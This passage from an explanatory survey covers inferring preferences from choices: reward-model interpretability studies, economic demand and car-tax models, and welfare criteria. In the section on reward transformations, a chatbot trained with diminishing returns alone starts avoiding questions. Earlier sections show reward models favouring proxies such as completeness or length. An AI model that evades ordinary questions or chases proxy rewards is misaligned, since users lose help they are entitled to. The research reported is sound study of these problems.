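The concave network won every comparison with XGBoost, but the simulated consumers behaved almost exactly as PEARL assumes. They maximised one fixed utility function within a budget, and XGBoost had to learn the effect of the budget from examples. With noisy data, the concave network even did better than the formula that had generated the purchases, which is surprising and suggests that details of the training mattered a great deal. Grześkiewicz acknowledges that the method doesn't allow for tastes that change over time or differ between people, as real shoppers' tastes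 do.

### Prices that respond to demand

The last two rows of the table concern a problem that can mislead any of these models. Suppose an ice-cream seller faces the demand

quantity = 100 − 10 × price + shock

On an ordinary day, the shock is 0, the price is $4 and the seller sells 100 − 10 × 4 = 60. On a festival day, the shock is 30. The seller expects the crowd, charges $6 and sells 100 − 10 × 6 + 30 = 70. In the data, a price that is $2 higher goes with 10 more sales, although each extra dollar reduces sales by 10 for a given shock. The price is correlated with the shock, which economists call price endogeneity.

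A flexible network trained on many such days, without information about festivals, would learn that people buy more ice cream when it costs more. It would still predict sales accurately as long as the seller kept setting prices the same way. A monotone network can't learn a rising curve, so it would fit a flat one, which implies that price has no effect on sales. The same problem doubled the estimated value of time in the earlier example of comfortable trains.

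The Singapore and Swissmetro surveys largely avoid this problem because researchers, not sellers, chose the prices people saw. But the respondents didn't have to pay them.

With market data, the usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes the price without affecting how much people want the product. For ice cream, a rise in the wholesale price of milk might serve as an instrument. Instruments are hard to find, and according to Grześkiewicz, a study of several goods needs at least two for each good. PEARL uses no instruments. It treats prices as part of the budget, holds preferences fixed, and models any departure from the best affordable bundle as a shock to demand.

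This mostly assumes the problem away. If tastes and prices regularly move together, a utility function fitted to the purchases can absorb part of the change in tastes, and the remaining departures will understate the shocks. The simulation hardly tests this. Grześkiewicz added the same small random number to each price and to the matching taste parameter, but the prices also varied independently between 1 and 10. The correlation between prices and tastes was therefore at most about 0.04, compared with 1 in the ice-cream example. The errors in the last two rows mostly reflect tastes that vary from one purchase to the next. A harder test would simulate a seller who sees the shocks and raises prices in response, and then check whether PEARL can predict what happens when prices change at random.

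## Reward models used to train language models

A travel model's inputs have obvious meanings, such as cost in dollars and time in minutes, but a chatbot's reward model takes the text of a prompt and an answer. Researchers must first find out which properties of the text affect the score, and then ask whether people care about them. The scores come from Bradley-Terry training on annotators' comparisons. Developers use them to shape how a chatbot behaves, so it matters whether they represent what the annotators prefer.

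### Dividing a score among parts of the network

While a language model processes an answer, it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to the list. The reward model turns the final list, h, into a score:

r = w · h + b

The reward model computes the score by multiplying each number in h by a learned weight, then adding up the results and a constant b. Since h is the sum of what the input text supplies and what each layer adds, the score splits into contributions from the text, each layer and the constant. Suppose h has two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0.5. If the input text supplies (1, 0), the first layer adds (0, 2) and the second adds (2, −1), then h is (3, 1) and the score is 5.5. The text contributes 2, the first layer −2, the second layer 5 and the constant 0.5.

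Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied this split to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has two components, an attention block that moves information between words and a feed-forward block that processes it. The feed-forward block in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. (The split is only approximate for ArmoRM, which scores 19 qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.)

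To test whether the components with large contributions also matter to the comparison, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer but replaced one component's output with that component's output for the rejected answer, and recorded how much the score changed. The table gives the rank correlation, across all 64 components, between the size of a component's contribution and the size of this change.

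| Pair of answers | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If attribution identified the components that mattered, these numbers would be close to 1. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing its output barely changed the score, while replacing the first feed-forward block's output changed it by 30.31.

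The result for the first block makes sense because attribution measures only what a block adds directly to the score, and everything later in the network depends on what the first block does. Zhao and Hastie described the same difference between direct and total effects for house prices. Nadaf suggests that altering late blocks has little effect because parallel parts of the network compensate. That can't explain the result for the last block, because only a rescaling step and the final sum come after it. The last block may add about the same amount to both answers' scores, in which case its contribution wouldn't affect which answer scores higher.

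The test used only one pair of answers per dimension, so each correlation describes a single example, and three pairs are too few to show that the correlation is typically negative. The general warning doesn't depend on these numbers, because Bilodeau and colleagues had already proved that attributions can fail to show how a network responds to changes.

Nadaf also tested the models for biases, using one to three pairs of answers per bias. With two pairs, Skywork appeared to penalise confident wording and ArmoRM to reward it. In another test, however, Nadaf found a direction in Skywork's internal numbers that corresponds to confidence, and pushing the numbers in that direction raised its score. Pushing them towards hedging raised it by nearly as much. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so the two directions may share some other quality that the model rewards, and neither test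 establishes what Skywork favours.

### Dividing a score among learned features

We would learn little about preferences from even a reliable division of the score among layers, because people don't have preferences about layers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the score among features that people can describe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

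They built their model, SARM, in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal numbers at the ends of 50 million pieces of text. For the larger version this gave 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.
2. They cut off the second half of the language model and attached the autoencoder in its place.
3. They trained the remaining layers and one weight per feature on about 80,000 comparisons, keeping the autoencoder fixed.

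The score is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. GPT-4o labelled the features from texts that activated them. A feature labelled as calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice had −0.00088.

The signs are sensible, but some labels are imprecise. The texts behind a feature labelled "ethical considerations" include both a warning against asking for sensitive information by email and an ordinary closing line inviting further questions, so the annotators may have liked either ethical answers or polite endings.

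As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. In a second dataset, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for anything else. Changing a weight can only affect answers that activate the feature, so the feature was active mainly on those preferred answers, even though the second dataset had played no part in choosing it. This shows that the feature detects something common to safe answers, which might be concern for safety or the standard wording of a refusal.

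The features also improve the model's predictions. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, while a conventional Skywork model scored 71.8. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size.

The ratio of two SARM weights depends on how the autoencoder scales its features, so it is not useful as a marginal rate of substitution. Dividing the weights would imply that one unit of "harmful advice" cancels 1.1 units of calculation, but one could double a feature's activation and halve its weight, which would change this ratio without changing any score. Ratios in a travel model are useful because they compare dollars and minutes, which have a meaning outside the model that the autoencoder's units lack.

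### Good reasoning or a complete answer

Labels can also look convincing and still be wrong. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards, and trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal numbers as it processed them. They then selected the features that best distinguished the two groups. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means no separation, these features scored 0.79. That score could make "good reasoning" seem like the right label for them.

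Among high-reward solutions, 99% contained a final answer in a box and all finished their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of low-reward solutions. The high-reward solutions were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A simple classifier using only these three properties ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly marked whether a solution was complete.

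Their control experiments support this warning better than they support the exact diagnosis. The 70% figure is imprecise, with a stated spread of 20 percentage points. A classifier that used the words of the solutions reached 84%, and still reached 83% after they removed the words associated with final answers. Other differences in vocabulary must therefore separate the groups too, and some of these could reflect the quality of the reasoning. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all, which suggests that the 0.79 came largely from fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 solutions.

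The experiment used a language model's internal numbers, so it doesn't directly test SARM. But the same suspicion applies to SARM's calculation feature, because two of the three example texts that Zhang and colleagues print for it end with a boxed final answer. A researcher could check this by scoring correct reasoning with the box removed and nonsense with a box added.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

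Some reward models can be queried more directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every possible single-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment from a model's vocabulary, which contains about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. This counterfactual query is exhaustive for one-token answers.

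Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One put "LOVE" at the top and words for violence and abuse at the bottom. The other put "freedom" at the top and mostly fragments of code at the bottom.

The ten models' scores also depended on how the question was framed. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, the ranking didn't simply reverse. Some answers scored well on both questions, including evasive ones such as "depends", and many scored badly on both. A reward model scores how good an answer is, and a code fragment is a bad answer to either question, so this isn't a fault in itself. But it means a high score for "love" can't be read as the value people place on love.

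The models also tended to favour common words. After adjustment for how positive or negative each word is, this tendency was still clear in two of the ten models for the "best" question and eight for the "worst" question.

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million comparisons among some 7,500 people, things and concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the visitors was 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Two models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. Five models ranked unconditional love first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Visitors ranked the universe first, but its average rank across the models was 320th.

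These visitors are a poor substitute for the annotators because they weren't a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a different question. The low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the models misrepresent the people who trained them.

The models' low ranking of "Black people" is hard to read as anybody's considered preference. Visitors ranked the term about 203rd, but its average rank across the models was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suggest that terms for minority groups appear disproportionately in answers that annotators rejected as unsafe. An annotator who rejects a racist answer is objecting to the racism, but the comparisons are also consistent with an objection to any mention of the group, so the model may learn to lower the score whenever the group is mentioned.

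### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Christian and colleagues suspected that some of the differences they saw came from this earlier training, and a follow-up confirmed it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and from Gemma on identical comparisons with identical settings. They then compared how the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends".

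The Llama version ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma version did. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. The original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any training on the comparisons.

The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions shrank with more data and largely disappeared at about 100,000 comparisons. A third family of models, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Two models from another research group had a large gap between them even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

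This is the identification problem with a finite dataset. Annotators who compare recipes and computer programs are not asked whether they value freedom over love, and their choices provide little information about it, so many reward functions fit those choices about equally well. Training finds one close to the model's starting point. On such questions, the score therefore mostly reflects the text that Meta or Google used to pretrain the model.

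### Describing the comparisons in words

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying the comparisons themselves. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to find features of the answers and check which ones predict the annotators' choices. They separate the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. If both answers in every pair are polite, for example, the data can't show whether annotators value politeness. In the seven datasets they studied, a small number of readable features accounted for most of the predictable pattern in people's choices. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at 5 to 10 in six datasets. One such feature was whether an answer had several paragraphs with headers.

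Chatbot answers differ in many ways that a short list of dimensions doesn't capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model propose 15 dimensions for describing these answers, which captured only 6% of the variation between them. Similar lists for moral dilemmas, films and wines captured 14% to 17%. Much of the remaining variation between answers may not matter to people, but a short list isn't enough to establish that.

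Another approach, introduced in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), has a language model study a set of comparisons and write principles that might explain them, such as a preference for concise answers. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that predictions from the same list of principles depended substantially on how the list was applied. In one method, a language model used the whole list to predict which answer people had chosen. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons, where coin flips would agree on half. The first predicted people's choices correctly 64.5% of the time and the second 60.7%.

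Refining the principles raised the agreement to 78% and brought both methods to about 65% accuracy. Annotators contradict each other, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 35% or so anyone could predict. The disagreement between the methods is more revealing, because it shows that the list leaves out trade-offs. A list containing "be correct" and "be brief" doesn't specify how much correctness to give up for brevity. A utility function has to contain that information, and here the language model that applies the list supplies it.

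### Whose preferences the score represents

Most reward models give each answer a single score that applies to all annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, contrasts PRISM, which records who made each judgement, with datasets that treat differences between users as noise. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), participants rated answers from 1 to 100, so researchers can estimate how much someone preferred one answer to another. In the Community Alignment dataset, people picked only the best of four answers, so the order of the other three is unknown.

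Pooling can produce a score that contradicts the majority, even if every annotator has a consistent ranking and makes no mistakes. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, they choose as follows:

| Pair | Actual choices | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% choose A | 42% choose A |
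| A or C | 60% choose A | 78% choose A |
| B or C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because it wins 70% of its comparisons, against 60% for A. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to favour B, although most annotators prefer A.

If the developer had never included C, the same people would have given A the higher score, so the ranking of A and B depends on which other answers are in the dataset. One could defend B as a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, but that defense relies on a view about how to combine people's interests, which the developer adopted by choosing a loss function.

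### Comparing scores across prompts

In training, the two answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. We can therefore add any amount to the scores for one prompt, and a different amount for another, without changing a single prediction:

new score = old score + c(prompt)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score can't be read as a probability, and that uses such as safety filters need an extra calibration step. If the best answer to a medical question scores 3 and the worst answer to a request for a poem scores 5, the higher score doesn't mean the poem is better.

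The zero point is just as arbitrary. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that the average score for the one-word answers was −30.4 from one Skywork model, −9.3 from its updated version, and +16.6 from another developer's model.

Training a chatbot on the scores doesn't settle the amounts either. In theory, the standard method ends with the following probability for each answer:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z

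Here β sets how strongly the scores count, and Z makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. It also doesn't affect a comparison of two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts. It does matter when answers are rejected for scoring below a fixed number, or when averages from different sets of prompts are compared.

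Gaps between scores are easier to compare, because equal gaps always predict equal choice shares. But a wide gap can reflect a trivial preference, such as that for £21 over £20. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer one joke to another (a gap of 4.6), and 73% prefer the safer of two answers about a drug dose (a gap of 1). A chatbot with unlimited capacity could learn the best response to both prompts, but a real one uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving one response can make another worse. In that trade-off, the better joke adds more than four times as much reward as the safer answer.

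### Averaging the scores

Training maximises the chatbot's average score, but annotators never choose between lotteries over answers, so the sizes of the gaps between scores come from an assumption about errors in their judgments. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the perceived difference in quality between two answers varies according to a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would be about as plausible and would give different gaps.

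The choice can change which behaviour gets rewarded in training. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer an adequate answer to a bad one, and 73% prefer an excellent answer to the adequate one. One chatbot always gives the adequate answer, while another gives the excellent answer 80% of the time and the bad one otherwise.

| Assumed errors | Adequate minus bad | Excellent minus adequate | Average advantage of the risky chatbot |
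|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.60 | 0.99 | −0.12 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 0.61 | +0.02 |

With logistic errors the reliable chatbot gets the higher average, and with normal errors the risky one does. The two assumptions' predictions differ only for the excellent answer against the bad one, where the shares are 99.6% and 99.8%, so it would take thousands of comparisons of that pair to tell which assumption is right. Even then, we would have learned about people's errors and still wouldn't know whether they would accept a 20% chance of a bad answer. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them to choose between the two chatbots.

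### Diminishing returns

Some developers train separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness and add up the scores. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, object that a very helpful answer can then make up for being dangerous. They borrow a remedy from economics, the Inada conditions, which formalize the idea that a hungry person gains more from a slice of bread than a well-fed one does. Among other things, the conditions require that each extra gram of bread adds less utility than the one before, and that the utility added per gram grows without limit as the amount a person has approaches zero.

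Their transformation replaces a score r with

log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

β × (r − τ) if r is at or below τ

where τ is a threshold for an acceptable answer and β (unrelated to the β in the previous formula) is a penalty. This is the version they used in their main experiment, with τ = 0 and β = 2, and they applied it only to harmlessness. The table shows its effect on three answers with the same total.

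| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | −0.61 |

The transformation also makes training risk-averse. Before the transformation, an equal chance of scoring 3 or −3 for harmlessness averaged 0, the same as a certain 0. Afterward, it averages (1.39 − 6)/2 ≈ −2.3, so the certain 0 is better.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained small chatbots with 2 billion parameters and had a larger language model compare them with a chatbot trained on the plain sum. The judge declared many ties, especially on harmlessness, and the table leaves them out.

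| Transformation | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 75% | 52% |
| Diminishing returns only (β = 1) | 88% | 7% |
| Penalty only (no logarithm) | 65% | 60% |

The full transformation made the chatbot less harmful without making it less helpful, and the penalty alone did nearly as well. Diminishing returns, the part that comes most directly from economics, did badly alone because the chatbot started avoiding questions. The formula also breaks the condition about the first crumb, since its slope below the threshold is a constant 2. It looks more like loss aversion, because the curve is twice as steep below the threshold as just above it. That factor of two is close to the average that Brown and colleagues found for people. This is probably a coincidence, since Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the settings by trying a small set of values and keeping those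 that won most often with the AI judge.

No annotator chose between risky and safe chatbots, so the curve doesn't describe anyone's attitude to risk. The curve also depends on where zero is, which the comparisons don't determine. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged, but it would move many answers from the penalised side of the threshold to the side with diminishing returns. A developer can correct for a uniform shift by adjusting τ. But if the shift differs between prompts, a single threshold will be strict on some questions and lenient on others, and a developer can't tell which from the comparisons.

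## Using a learned utility to judge public policy

A government can use a learned utility function in three ways. It can forecast what people will do under the current rules, which requires only the predictive reading. It can forecast what they will do under an untried rule, which requires at least part of the preference reading, because whatever the forecast relies on has to stay the same when the rule changes. And it can judge whether the new rule would make people better off, which requires the welfare reading as well.

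### Route recommendations in Google Maps

The Google Maps model shows how much a learned reward can achieve without anyone interpreting it. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model meant to recommend the routes that drivers would choose for themselves. It assigns a reward to each move from one stretch of road to the next and recommends the route with the highest total. Worldwide, the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took 49.6% of the time, up from 42.8% under the earlier hand-tuned rule.

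Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are numbers that each apply to one stretch of road. The neural network, which uses features such as travel time, distance and road surface, has only 144,000. The table shows how well each part predicted drivers' routes in nine test areas.

| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
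| One number for each stretch of road | 49.3% |
| Both | 50.3% |

The separate numbers helped more than the network did, although we can't tell from them why drivers favour a road. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it had a gate, even though the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. That reward corrected an error in the map and isn't evidence that drivers like passing through the gate.

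This misreading does no harm to a driver who just wants a good route. But if someone corrected the map without retraining the model, the bonus for the gated stretch would remain and could send too many drivers that way. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect what users want. The road features they name also don't include a price, so a planner couldn't use the model to estimate how much drivers would pay to save time.

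### The Lucas argument and the Danish car tax

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a good summary of past behaviour can fail when the government changes the rules. People adapt to the rules they live under, so their behaviour partly reflects those rules. Suppose people in a country with a high tax on new cars replace their cars every 12 years on average. The tax raises both the price of new cars and the resale price of old ones. A tax cut would change both prices, so people would probably replace their cars at a different age. A forecaster who knew how much people would pay for a newer car could work out the new age.

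Economists call a model structural if it infers preferences and beliefs, and reduced-form if it only summarises behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that reduced-form models can also forecast the effects of a tax change if the tax has varied enough in the past, because the researcher can then include it as an input. The case for inferring preferences is strongest when the tax has varied little.

*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) uses Denmark's tax on new cars as its main example. The tax was as high as 150%, according to an early version of the study, *Equilibrium trade in automobile markets* (2019). The published version fits a structural model to nearly 39 million observations of Danes keeping, buying or selling cars. The model's utility function is a traditional economic one, not a neural network. It also calculates used-car prices, so a simulated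 tax cut changes the value of every car on the road.

Their simulations show that Denmark could raise more revenue by lowering the tax rate on new cars. This requires buyers to respond strongly. On a car that costs 100,000 kroner before tax, cutting the rate from 150% to 100% lowers the tax from 150,000 kroner to 100,000, so sales would have to rise by half for this tax alone to bring in as much as before. Rawat and Rust report that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would increase total revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most Danes better off.

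No summary of Danish behaviour under the old tax could have produced these forecasts. But they are still simulations, and Rust is an author of both the study and the survey that praises it. The model fits the data well, but those data come from the old tax system, so the fit supports only the predictive reading. Denmark reformed its car taxes in 2007, and people then bought noticeably different cars. Researchers could test such a model by fitting it to data from before the reform and forecasting purchases after it. The claim that most people would be better off also assumes that they choose cars in their own interest.

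Field experiments offer more direct evidence for Lucas's argument. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin of a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. Todd and Wolpin fitted a structural model to data from families who had not received the payments, and it accurately predicted the behaviour of those who had.

### Forecasts that don't depend on the choice of reward function

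Structural models can fail in the same way as reduced-form ones if their rewards are wrong, and many reward functions fit the same choices (potential shaping produces infinitely many). Some forecasts are the same under all of these reward functions, and *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which ones.

They illustrate the problem with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10 from selling equipment. A researcher can see the firm's choices and its profits before these three amounts are counted, but not the amounts. Researchers usually fill this gap by assuming either the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero. Both assumptions are wrong here, yet each gives a model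 that reproduces the firm's behaviour exactly.

Suppose the government subsidises entry, either by paying the firm 0.9 or by covering 10% of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so the two subsidies are equal. The table shows the forecasts for a firm that is outside the market when demand is low.

| | True costs | Scrap value assumed to be 0 | Fixed cost assumed to be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
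| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value, subsidy of 0.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gain in the firm's value, subsidy of 10% | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

All three versions give the same answer for the payment of 0.9, because the firm's choices reveal how much better or worse entering is than staying out, and the researcher only has to add a known amount to one side. The percentage subsidy requires the entry cost itself, which the choices don't reveal. Assuming a scrap value of zero makes the estimated entry cost negative, so the 10% subsidy becomes a small tax. Assuming a fixed cost of zero gives an estimated subsidy of 11.35 and an estimated scrap value of 120. That version forecasts that an active firm facing medium demand will almost always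 leave the market, collect the scrap value and enter again later, with a 0.4% chance of staying when the correct figure is 69.6%.

The next table gives the general results for a reward function that the researcher has not restricted to a particular formula.

| Change | Do all reward functions that fit give the same forecast of behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to a reward | Yes |
| Removing an option | Yes, unless this also changes the situations people can be in, which requires a further check |
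| Adding an option | If its reward is a known mixture of existing rewards |
| Changing a reward by a percentage | Only in special cases |
| Giving one group another group's rewards | Only in special cases |
| Changing what actions lead to | Generally not |

The last row covers the earlier example of an injury that stops exercise from making a person fit. A correct formula for the reward can make some of these forecasts reliable. In the firm example, the researcher knows the profit at each level of demand, so all three versions forecast the same behaviour if the three levels become equally likely in every period. More forecasts are also reliable when a choice doesn't affect later situations, as in most travel models.

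Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same contrast in real data on American farmland. Each year, the owner of a field either plants crops or doesn't, and past choices affect the cost of planting. One version of their model assumed that leaving a field without crops never involves a switching cost. The other used farmland prices instead, assuming that a field's price equals its value to the owner. Both versions forecast that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7%.

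The two versions predicted opposite effects from a simulated fertiliser tax. Resting a field for a year lets the soil recover, which reduces the need for fertiliser, so the tax raised the cost of replanting by a tenth of the estimated benefit of a rest. The first version put the average cost of planting at $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year's rest, as if resting did great harm. The estimated benefit was therefore negative, so the tax acted as a subsidy and cropland rose by 32%. Adding land prices exposed this mistake, which the choices alone could not have done. The costs were then $1,229 and $1,119, and the tax reduced cropland.

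Changes in welfare are harder to determine than changes in behaviour. The two networks, for example, gave different gains from cheaper driving. This can happen even when each option's score depends only on that option. Suppose one reward function gives two options the values 0 and 1, and another gives them 10 and 11. Under both functions, people choose the second option 73% of the time, and 88% of the time if a reform doubles all the rewards. But the log-sum measure rises by 0.8 with the first function and by 10.8 with the second. Adding a known amount to a reward avoids this problem, which is why the welfare gains from the payment of 0.9 agree in the table.

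Where the forecasts differ, a researcher can report the whole range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to calculate upper and lower limits on quantities such as average welfare. Mild assumptions narrow the range. For instance, if industry experts know only that entry costs between 5 and 15, the 10% subsidy is worth between 0.5 and 1.5, which rules out both bad forecasts in the firm example. A range is less convenient than a single number, but it shows how much of the answer comes from the data.

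### Confidence intervals for flexible rewards

Even a forecast that is the same for every reward function that fits the data has sampling error, because it is estimated from a limited number of observed choices. Standard formulas give confidence intervals when the reward has a few parameters, but they don't apply to a flexible neural network. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to calculate valid intervals in this case.

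Their method starts from the log-probability reward, which in the gym example made the person appear never to think ahead. This reward may be a badly wrong description of what people want, but it differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. Potential shaping changes the value of every decision rule by the same amount, so the difference in value between two rules is still correct. A researcher can therefore train a network to predict choices and compare decision rules using the logarithms of its predicted probabilities as rewards. The same approach can be used to calculate what people would lose if an option were removed, such as when a hospital stops offering a treatment.

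The estimate still inherits the network's errors, so they add a correction based on choices that the network did not train on. Suppose people choose between a train and a car, and the choice doesn't affect their later situations. The value of always taking the train minus the value of always driving is then log(P) − log(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the train. The correction is

average over new choices of [α(chosen option) − sum over options of P(option) × α(option)]

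where α measures how strongly the answer depends on each option's reward. In this example, α is 1/P for the train and −1/(1 − P) for the car, so the sum is zero.

Imagine that 75% of people in 1,000 new choices take the train. One network predicted 70% and another predicted 80%.

| Network's prediction | Uncorrected difference | Correction | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | +0.24 | 1.09 |
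| 80% | 1.39 | −0.31 | 1.07 |

Calculating the difference directly from the 75% gives 1.10, so both corrected figures are nearly right. This direct calculation is possible because everyone is in the same situation; with thousands of situations, most would have too few choices for it. The spread of the α values also gives the margin of error. For the first network, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 1.21. When choices affect later situations, the correction includes another term for errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

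van der Laan and colleagues prove that the remaining error depends on squares and products of the original errors, so errors of around 10% leave something like 1%. This could remove much of the variation between training runs that made the Singapore estimates so unstable. However, the theory requires that small errors in the reward have only a small effect on the answer. That is true of an average over many travellers but not of the slope of a demand curve at a single price, which a small ripple can reverse.

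The intervals are also valid only if people follow the logit rule exactly and the researcher knows the discount factor. They don't allow for the careless answers that distorted the gambling data. The comparison of decision rules holds only if actions lead to the same results as before. Otherwise the researcher must again assume part of the reward, and if the assumption is wrong, more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. In the firm example, a researcher who set the scrap value to zero could become almost certain that a 10% subsidy discourages entry.

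### Welfare when choices conflict

Suppose these problems are solved and a network has learned exactly how people choose. If their choices depend on a reference point, someone still has to decide whether the reference point should count. Consider a slow train and a fast one that saves an hour but costs $25 more. A commuter values an hour at $20, but losses of time or money count double. If the commuter normally takes the slow train, switching means a gain of $20 and a loss of 2 × $25 = $50, so the commuter doesn't switch. If the commuter normally takes the fast train, switching means a gain of $25 and a loss of 2 × $20 = $40, so the commuter doesn't switch then either.

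A network that has the usual train as an input could predict both choices perfectly. But if a planner used its scores to measure welfare, the commuter would count as worse off when the planner replaced the slow train with the fast one, and worse off again if the planner reversed the decision a year later.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that uses only choices. One option is better than another if people never choose the other when both are available, however the choice is presented. This commuter always takes the fast train if it costs less than $10 extra and always takes the slow one if it costs more than $40 extra. An hour is therefore worth between $10 and $40, and the criterion doesn't rank the trains when the difference is $25. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices made under a clear misunderstanding, which can narrow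 the range. If a timetable misprint had led people to think the fast train saved only ten minutes, their choices wouldn't count.

This criterion suits a learned reward quite well. A researcher can change the usual train in the network's input, leave everything else the same, and check whether the ranking flips. The results are reliable only if the training data include people with different usual trains in otherwise similar situations. The main drawback is that the criterion would be inconclusive for many real policies.

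Other economists treat loss aversion as a mistake and try to recover the preferences people would have without it. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) use prospect theory to estimate how people choose, then leave out loss aversion and probability weighting when giving advice. For the commuter, this means weighting losses the same as gains instead of twice as much. An hour is then worth $20, so the slow train is better.

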